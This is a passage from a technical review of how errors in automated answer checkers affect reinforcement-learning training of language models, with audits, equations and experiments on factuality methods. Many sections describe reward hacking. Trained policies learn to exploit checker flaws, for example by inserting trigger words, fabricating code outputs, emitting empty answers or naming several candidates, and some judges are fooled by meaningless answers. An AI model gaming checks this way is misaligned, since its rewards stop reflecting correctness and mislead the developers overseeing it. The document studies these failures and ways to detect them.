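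A reference can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers found that 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were correct. The reference was incomplete or the matcher had missed an equivalent form. People who label answers by comparing them with the reference will repeat its mistakes, so they should look up the fact themselves.

Extraction fails when the program reads the wrong part of the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only the extraction method can move a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Extracting claims from long answers is even less stable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

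An automated checker can be wrong because its search finds nothing, finds a page about someone else with the same name, or finds a page that contains an error. The judge can also misread good evidence. A developer can distinguish search errors from misreadings by giving the judge the passage that the human labeller relied on. If the verdict changes, the error came from the search.

### Rule matchers reject too much, and judges accept too much

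*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and it agreed closely with two people on a sample of 1,000. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the matcher accepts, or one minus the false-negative rate. The recall figures for mathematics are averages over four datasets.

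| Matcher | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | at least 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The matchers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about one correct answer in ten in mathematics and about half in general science. In one case, a matcher rejected "45°" because the reference answer was π/4. The matchers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only those models solve, which have more complex answers.

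High precision for one policy doesn't guarantee high precision for another. Suppose a matcher has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9 on a policy that is right 80% of the time. Its false-positive rate is then 3.6%. On a policy that is right 20% of the time, the same matcher would have a precision of only 0.86.

Language models used as judges usually err toward accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition mathematics problems in which a rule matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.50. Exceptions include a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

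Judges do much better on ordinary cases than on disputed ones. In Yan and colleagues' study, the best judges were right more than 90% of the time on the main test, but the best score was 72.6% on a set of 1,000 answers that had split five strong judges three to two. Rejecting every answer in this set would have scored 70.9%, since 709 were wrong. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers in this set.

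Some judges even accept answers that have no content. Huang and colleagues gave 16 judges a range of meaningless or manipulative answers, and one small mathematics model accepted one type of these answers 78% of the time. Large general-purpose models did better, though most still accepted some. Two small judges trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning were the hardest to fool, accepting about 1% at most. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be fooled. When Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, it became more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with some of the manipulative ones.

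In Huang and colleagues' tests, running the matcher first and sending only its rejections to a judge raised recall by about three points with little loss of precision. But every wrong answer that the matcher rejects also goes to the judge, so the combination accepts at least as many wrong answers as the judge would alone. With the error rates from the competition problems, J would fall from 0.90 for the matcher alone to at most 0.66 for the combination.

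### Fuzzing the checker

An audit of the starting policy's answers can't reveal a weakness in the checker that those answers don't trigger. Software testers look for such weaknesses by fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of odd inputs and records which ones cause a failure.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures the errors of four rule matchers without human labels. Software rewrites each reference answer in ways that are certain to keep its meaning, so any rejection is a false negative. It also makes rewrites that are certain to change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. The study collected 307,420 verdicts this way. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an audit of this kind, four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. One matcher also accepted any number that was off by one if the reference was at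 least 10,000. This bug would not affect a year such as 1883, but it would let through a large population figure that was off by one.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests a checker on whole generated responses, such as ones that contradict themselves or mention the right number before concluding with a wrong one. The checker and a stricter one both grade each response, and the developer reads the cases that only the first accepts. Ray tried this on simple arithmetic with a checker deliberately built to take the first number it found. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced that to 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest.

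Since Ray planted these bugs himself, the counts show that fuzzing can find such bugs but don't measure how common they are. He also tested Math-Verify, which accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number in passing without marking a final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the developer meant to require. A stricter program rejected all ten, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. In a separate test on structured commands, a validator accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but it had failed to parse any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also knows how many answers the checker could parse.

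The method should also work for factual answers. For the Yo-Yo Ma question, a fuzzer could generate "Paris or New York", "not Paris" and "Paris, Texas", which the checker should reject even though they all contain the reference answer.

### How often claim checkers are wrong

The most detailed audit for long answers so far is Amatya and colleagues' October 2026 check of VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Each saw the question, the sentence the claim came from and up to ten search results, and judged the claim from that evidence alone. If the results did not settle a claim, it counted as unsupported. Both annotators decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

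The two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims they both labelled. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. That works out to about 122 claims accepted, 4 of them wrongly, and about 81 rejected, 28 of them wrongly.

The sample contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates need the same weighting as before. In the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average, or 43%. If the audit's rates held for these biographies, the evidence would support about 17 of the claims, or 62%. The false-positive rate would be about 3%, the false-negative rate 32% and J about 0.65. These estimates are rough because they apply rates from two kinds of question to one, and because claims on which two people agree are probably easier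 to judge.

The audit tested how well VeriScore judges claims from its search results, but not whether the search found the right pages. Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of the source by rechecking the biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article. Factual precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, while the web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Two of the trained models moved from below the untrained model to above it. The answers were the same in both tests, so a policy's measured accuracy, and even its rank, can depend on which source the checker uses.

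How a checker treats inconclusive evidence matters just as much. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, fact-checkers marked a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it. VeriScore instead rejects a claim unless evidence supports it. In Song and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, 55% of the claims would pass under VeriScore's rule and 97% under the fact-checkers' rule.

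A rule that fails only contradicted claims, like Binary RAR's, also relies on the verdict that judges seem to get wrong most often. For *LLMpedia* (2026), an encyclopedia generated by a language model, a human expert checked 99 of a judge's verdicts against the Wikipedia passages the judge had used. The expert agreed with 94% of the "insufficient evidence" verdicts and 88% of the "supported" ones, but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. The usual problem was deciding whether a passage contradicted a claim or failed to mention it. The expert could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

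Without human labels, comparing two checkers gives only a range for the share of claims that are unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against text, found 28.8% unsupported, and a general language model found 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The study concludes that the true rate cannot be determined from these figures. The checkers agreed more on how topics compared, and both found more unsupported claims in finance than in any other topic.

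Few projects audit the judge they later use as a reward. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write weather reports, is an exception. Three meteorologists and three candidate judges labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neither. The labels from one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the meteorologists' labels about as well as the meteorologists' agreed with one another. It almost never labelled a claim supported when a meteorologist had labelled it refuted, or the reverse. The researchers then used this judge for training.

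### How often people are wrong

A checker's agreement with human raters is good evidence of its accuracy only if the raters are accurate. In 2024, SAFE's developers compared it with existing human labels for about 16,000 claims from biographies, and it agreed with 72% of them. The developers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. If that proportion held for all the disagreements, the human labels were wrong for at least 21% of the claims. Some of these errors may reflect the evidence the raters had, since they had consulted Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web.

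More recent findings on lay raters are less discouraging. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowd workers to fight misinformation, reports that the workers' judgments of truthfulness compare well with expert standards. Workers who came back for further tasks spent more time on them and did better.

Even experts can misjudge hard claims. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The specialists chose the questions from fields they had published in. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those contained an error that the researchers had planted or adapted from real model failures. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since four in five contained errors, the specialists must have missed at least 24% of the errors, and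 possibly almost half.

The specialists did much better when they didn't have to check claims from scratch. In a second phase, a fact-checking model challenged the existing labels and supplied its evidence, and the specialists decided which side was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. Part of that gain came from the models, which did the searching. The result still suggests that people are better at weighing evidence than at finding it, at least when a single claim can take hours to check.

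These errors also distort the audit of the checker. If Amatya and colleagues' two annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, their 78% agreement implies that each was wrong about 13% of the time. In an audit with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, labels with that error rate would give a perfect checker a J of only about 0.75, the same as the flawed checker in the first example. Mistakes that the labeller and the checker share, however, such as relying on the same outdated page, make the checker look better than it is.

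A second person should review every case where the checker and the first labeller disagree, mixed with a random sample of cases where they agree, without knowing which are which. If the reviewer saw only the disagreements, any changed label would favour the checker, so J could only rise.

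## What a wrong checker does to training

An audit measures how often a checker misjudges an individual answer. During training, the checker judges millions of answers, and each verdict affects which answers the policy gives next. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers may only slow training, or it may leave the policy unable to do the task at all, depending mostly on whether the policy can learn what makes the checker err.

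### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. A wrong answer earns a reward of 1 with probability FPR, and a right answer with probability 1 − FNR, so the average reward is

$$E[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,c = \text{FPR} + Jc$$

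If a share p of the policy's answers is right, the average over all of them is FPR + Jp. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

$$(\text{FPR} + Jc) - (\text{FPR} + Jp) = J(c - p)$$

A perfect checker would give a signal of c − p, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the fraction of answers the policy gets right. Random errors multiply that signal by J, which is 1 − FPR − FNR. The audited checker has a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 15%, so its J is 0.75. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a right answer scores on average 0.60 above the group's mean and a wrong one 0.15 below it. With a perfect checker, the figures would be 0.80 and 0.20.

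If J is positive, right answers earn more reward on average and accuracy rises. If J is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness, so accuracy changes only by chance. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more reward on average and training makes the policy less accurate.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which checker errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, after this division, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of answers that the checker accepts. They estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5, but their formula gives that figure for a policy that is right about half the time. If both error rates are 25% and the policy is right 95% of the time, J/σ is a quarter of its value with a perfect checker, so random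 errors slow the last gains most.

Without a KL penalty, any positive J should in theory eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect checker. With a penalty, the final accuracy depends on J. Under the earlier formula for perfect training with a KL coefficient of β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). If 20% of answers are right at the start and β is 0.1, accuracy would end near 100% with J at 0.75 but at 83% with J at 0.3, however long training lasts. With β at 0.001, as in some of the training runs described earlier, accuracy would end near 100% for both values of J.

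Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and reversing some of the verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty. The starting model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
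| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The early steps of training explain this better than the paper's formulas for late training, which the paper connects with the result but which favour a checker without false negatives, the kind that did worse here. For groups of eight and a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is about 0.75 with false negatives alone and 0.60 with false positives alone. When a checker with only false negatives accepts very few answers, all of them are right and each gets a large advantage.

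Gupta and Joshi describe a harsher test, in which researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. J averaged 0.2 over all the questions, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than failure. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that a particular model will learn.

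One group of results seems to contradict the theory. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, for which J is 0, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on a 2025 competition.

Some researchers think that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a probability, amplifies the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code. Others suspect that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data, because when given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group thinks the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and reports gains on other models too. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. They recommend a comparison run with random rewards and tests on questions newer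 than the model, since a rising score on an old benchmark may have little to do with the checker.

### An error that the policy can repeat

The formula for J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose that eight answers to the Yo-Yo Ma question include two that say "Paris", one that says "Paris or New York" and five that say "New York". The checker accepts anything that contains "Paris", so three answers earn 1. The mean is 0.375, the standard deviation is 0.484, and all three get the same advantage:

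$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29$$

The other five get −0.77. A stricter checker would have given the two right answers 1.73 and the answer with both cities −0.58.

The checker accepted one of six wrong answers here, so its J is 0.83, higher than the audited checker's 0.75. But it passes the same kind of wrong answer every time. If the error were random, a different wrong answer would pass each time, and every kind would become less common on average.

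Naming two cities is also easier to repeat than answering correctly, because the policy can do it for anybody but has to know Ma's birthplace to answer "Paris". If its best guess is right 40% of the time and its second-best 20%, naming both earns an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for naming only the best guess. As the policy names two cities more often, the false-positive rate rises and J falls, even though the checker is the same.

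*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on a feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

### Experiments with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues studied these errors with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker and trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often each model then answered new sums correctly on the first try.

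| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
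| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular word left Qwen3 almost unable to add, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered its score by three points. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and usually went on to calculate properly, but when the word was "python", it wrote code, made up an output and reported that as the answer. Training rewards the whole answer, so it reinforced everything that tended to accompany the trigger word.

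To predict which triggers are dangerous, the researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They took the answers containing the trigger, calculated the advantage that a perfect checker would have given each one, and averaged. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. They then trained OLMo3 with a series of three-word triggers:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
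|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger phrase with a negative value led to collapse, with the model repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer trigger with about the same value did no harm because it disappeared from the answers before training could reinforce it. Triggers with positive values stopped progress early because once nearly every answer contained the trigger, all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy had nothing more to learn from.

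An audit of the starting policy could easily rank these checkers wrongly. For example, one checker halved the 10% tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The policy also matters. A Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the worst trigger in the first table had no effect on it.

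Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo3 inserted repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then learned addition, because there was a way around the error. But if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the policy gets no useful signal on that subject.

All of these errors were artificial and the task was narrow, but the pattern held across three repeated runs and on a model with 32 billion parameters.

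### Errors that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with a judge they had trained themselves. They used a rule matcher first and sent its rejections to a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. With an untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training the judge to check answers raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers that the matcher had rejected. Yet the policy trained with this judge peaked at 55.6%, hardly more than the 55.0% with the matcher alone. Gupta and Joshi report that this policy's reward diverged from its true accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, near step 450.

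Other judges failed more severely. In one case from the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps.

Wrong reference answers have a different effect. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers replaced references with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points when they replaced a tenth of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Each wrong reference rewards a particular mistake that the model can't exploit on other questions, which may be why accuracy eroded instead of collapsing. But the model already tends to make these mistakes, so it produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

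### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training raises the reward while making the policy less accurate. They assume that the checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share a of all answers, and a share h of those are wrong, then the share of right answers is a(1 − h). Suppose that a rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 30% to 60%. The reward has gone up by a third, but right answers have fallen from 42% to 32%. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

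$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1 - h)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from the shift towards accepted errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changes to the model's parameters most quickly raise the log-probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share of accepted errors, h, grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

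The second term is never negative and gets larger as h does, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to a further increase. The first term measures spillover. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. For instance, training that makes "Paris" more likely may also make "Paris or New York" more likely. A negative first term can stop the growth in accepted errors.

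The paper also proves that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors. The checker could give the same verdicts when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong. The sampled answers, rewards and updates would then follow the same probabilities in both cases, so an alarm based on them would go off equally often. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of right answers.

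The proof assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness in the record. A person who recognizes "Paris or New York" as a dodge adds information, and so does a second checker that makes different mistakes.

In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

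### What this implies for facts

None of these experiments trained a model to recall facts, so the following three effects are inferences from how the errors work.

A claim checker that requires supporting text rejects most claims about poorly documented people, whether true or false. For those claims, the false-positive rate is near 0, the false-negative rate is near 1 and J is close to 0, so the reward barely distinguishes true claims from invented ones. Dropping such a claim from a long biography still raises factual precision, so the policy would learn to omit claims about these people, even ones it could get right.

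An average over topics can hide this. A J of 0.65 could be the average of 0.9 on 70% of the claims and 0.07 on the other 30%. An audit for factual training should therefore report error rates separately for well-documented and obscure subjects.

When a source is mistaken, training rewards the policy for repeating the mistake. If the retrieved page gives Ma's birth year as 1951, the checker accepts 1951 and rejects 1955 every time. J for that question is −1 if all the policy's wrong answers are 1951, and between −1 and 0 if only some of them are. In the experiment with reversed rewards, practice on other mathematics problems could make up for the bad questions, but learning other musicians' birth years can't correct Ma's. The harm probably doesn't spread far beyond that one fact, so it would hardly affect overall accuracy.

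A judge without documents is unlikely to correct an error it shares with the policy, as in the earlier example of a judge that treated New York as Ma's birthplace. A panel of judges may help less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Reported result | Cost | Limit |
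|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the references | The only remedy that worked on wrong references | Someone has to look up the answers | Helps only with the references someone checks |
| Second checker for rejected answers | 2.3 to 2.8 points more accuracy | 6% to 26% more time | Leaves existing false positives and may add new ones |
| Judge retrained on inputs that fooled it | Average false positives fell from 655 to 42, with no collapses | Finding the inputs and retraining | Newly found inputs still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
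| Trusted checker on some steps | Every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay | Trusted verdicts on 10% of steps | Preventing collapse took every second step |
| Labels for some accepted answers | 95.2% correct in the digit task, up from 2.2% | Labels for a quarter of accepted answers | One small artificial task |

The results for corrected references and the retrained judge come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The retrained judge was tested with only one policy.

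When a matcher rejects too many correct answers, the natural remedy is to add a second checker. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised scores on mathematics by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Scores rose by 3.6 points on general science, where the matcher accepted fewer than half of the correct answers. Factual answers in free text are probably closer to the science case. For poorly documented claims, the second checker would need a different source, because another judge reading the same inadequate search results could not check them any better.

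The trusted checks in Egashira and colleagues' experiment worked even though the policy kept using the trigger word, because it also learned to calculate correctly. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the trusted steps. When the trigger was "python", a trusted check on every tenth step was too rare to undo the harm from the flawed steps in between.

Their trusted checker was a program that took almost no compute to run, and no equivalent program exists for checking facts. In a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a tenth of the steps would contain more than 500,000 answers. If each were a biography that took a professional nine minutes to check, checking them all would take about 80,000 hours. In practice, the "trusted" checker would be a slower automatic one with better sources, and training could exploit its errors too.

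Moya and colleagues' method needs labels only for accepted answers. It calculates which change to the parameters would make the labelled errors less likely, removes the part that would affect the reward's growth, and adds the rest to the normal update. It depends on the labelled errors resembling the unlabelled ones, so it is better suited to correcting a widespread trick than thousands of unrelated false facts.

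Developers who know a checker's error rates can also adjust the training updates to compensate. One version estimates the false-negative rate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, but it failed when the reference answers were wrong and drawn from the model's own errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. A KL penalty can prevent a total collapse, but Rad and colleagues warn that it can't make a misleading checker informative.

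### Warning signs during a run

The most useful number to watch is the gap between the reward and accuracy measured by a different method. This gap was large in Ray's toy experiment, in which a search program selected answer templates by their reward. With a flawed arithmetic checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but a stricter checker found only 15% of the answers correct. With the stricter checker as the reward, both figures were 0.76, so someone comparing only the rewards would have preferred the flawed run.

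A person, or a slower checker that uses other sources, could examine 200 accepted answers every hundred training steps. If the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 20%, the increase would be 2.8 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The sample should also include rejected answers, because the policy may be learning to leave out claims that are true but poorly documented.

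Some signs require no labels:

- One opening, phrase or format spreads through answers to unrelated questions.
- The reward rises abruptly to near its maximum. In the sums experiment, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50.
- Answers become empty, switch language or name several candidates.
- The acceptance rate for one topic falls to almost nothing, or the policy stops mentioning the topic.

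Each of these is a reason to read some answers, but none proves that accuracy is falling. The answers beginning with "Certainly", for example, were mostly correct. Automatic detectors can't yet replace that reading. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on coding agents in which showing a detector ten attempts at once raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1, but it scored at most 0.4 on tricks that involved the meaning of the task.

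If the gap has opened, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before it appeared, add the wrongly accepted answers to the checker's tests, and fix the checker before resuming training. Ray recommends rerunning those tests with new variants, because a fix may block only the exact wording that exposed the bug. A fix may also make the checker reject correct answers in other formats, so the developer also needs to measure the false-negative rate again.

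## Testing whether the trained model is more accurate

A policy trained against a checker will usually score higher on that checker, even if its answers are no more accurate. It will probably also score higher on similar checkers, because they search the same sources and make the same mistakes. To find out whether accuracy has improved, a developer needs tests that are independent of the reward.

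### Tests beyond the training checker

One safeguard is to test the model with a different checker from the one used in training and, if possible, different evidence. In their study of copying, Pham and colleagues used a test judge from a different model family and included three sets of questions not used in training. All the methods they compared with their own raised the training reward, but two judges that read whole answers did not prefer any of the resulting models to the starting model.

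A stronger judge may not be enough to test whether the trained model is more accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the standard of quality. Its answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

People should therefore label a sample of claims from both models as right or wrong, without knowing which model wrote each one. Suppose that 33% of the starting model's claims are wrong and 25% of the trained model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the developer needs about 500 claims from each model, and more if many of them come from the same answers.

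The number of claims matters too, as the original *FactAlign* results show. *FactAlign* labels an answer as good if its F₁@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as good if the evidence supports every claim in it. It then trains on these labels with KTO, an algorithm similar to DPO that doesn't need pairs of answers. For the small model Gemma-2B, F₁@100 rose from 0.617 to 0.865, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1.

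The score would have been about 87 with the new number of claims and the old precision, but only about 64 with the new precision and the old number of claims. Almost all of the gain therefore came from making more claims, and each answer contained about 12 more unsupported ones.

Small changes in a test can reverse its result. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model's word probabilities as it writes. The adapter seemed to raise the model's TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points when 27% of the benchmark had been used as training data. When trained on a different benchmark, it lowered the score on the full set of 817 questions by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Sun attributes most of the original gain to the overlap between training and test data. But a second experiment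 with the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points, so the overlap alone cannot explain the gain.

The choice of judge mattered even more. The adapter scored 1 point above the unmodified model with one judge, 3 points below it with the same judge and a different prompt, and 21 points below it with another judge. Leaving out refusals turned the 1-point lead into a 2.2-point deficit.

Chance also limits how small a difference such a test can detect. In Sun's experiments, changing the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points, and even the full benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Asking the model to criticize and revise its answers raised its score by 12 points on the first 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

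Training adds further variation, so a developer should repeat the whole training run, not just the test. Gupta and Joshi report that several central results in their survey rest on a single run, or on one pairing of a policy with a judge. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Five methods rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. The methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, Chen and colleagues' method (which the study calls FactGRPO), and FAITH, which puts an estimate of the policy's knowledge into the prompt and the reward.

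In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a question as known if at least one of six sampled answers matches the reference, and the model as honest if all six mean the same thing. They put these labels in the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the reference answer. They then train it with PPO, where a correct answer adds 1 to the part of the reward that depends on the labels. For a new question, the finished system uses one extra model to predict the labels and another to correct the answer using Wikipedia.

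With Llama-3-8B, the full system answered 74.3% of known questions correctly, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the labels accounted for 10.8 points of this 12.8-point gain, and PPO for only 1.5.

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup, as far as the released code and data allowed. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

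| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, factual precision on biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3-8B model, change in F₁@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B, change in F₁@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
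| FactGRPO, factual precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, average gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

The released FactAlign model gives the clearest positive result. On the same 190 prompts, it made about as many claims per answer as its starting model (45 versus 46), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain was slightly larger when Wikipedia replaced web search.

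The failed FactAlign retraining is weaker evidence against the method because it left out the general preference data included in the original training. *FactAlign* had already reported that the method did not improve the score without those data. FLAME's lower win rate is also hard to interpret because the researchers had to substitute for its unreleased reward models and its retired judge model.

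KnowRL was sensitive to its settings. With the paper's settings and its initial fine-tuning stage, the model almost never refused during training. In four runs that used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the fine-tuning, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions.

The FactGRPO rerun had only about a tenth of the original reinforcement learning, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because part of it appeared before reinforcement learning began. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone raised average precision by about 11 points. In the common benchmark described below, fine-tuning left precision almost unchanged on both sets of long answers. On biographies, for example, it went from 35.1% to 35.3%.

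### One starting model, one set of tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same tests. For short answers, they used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all of TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. For long answers, they used biography prompts and Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for facts, and checked the answers with VeriScore.

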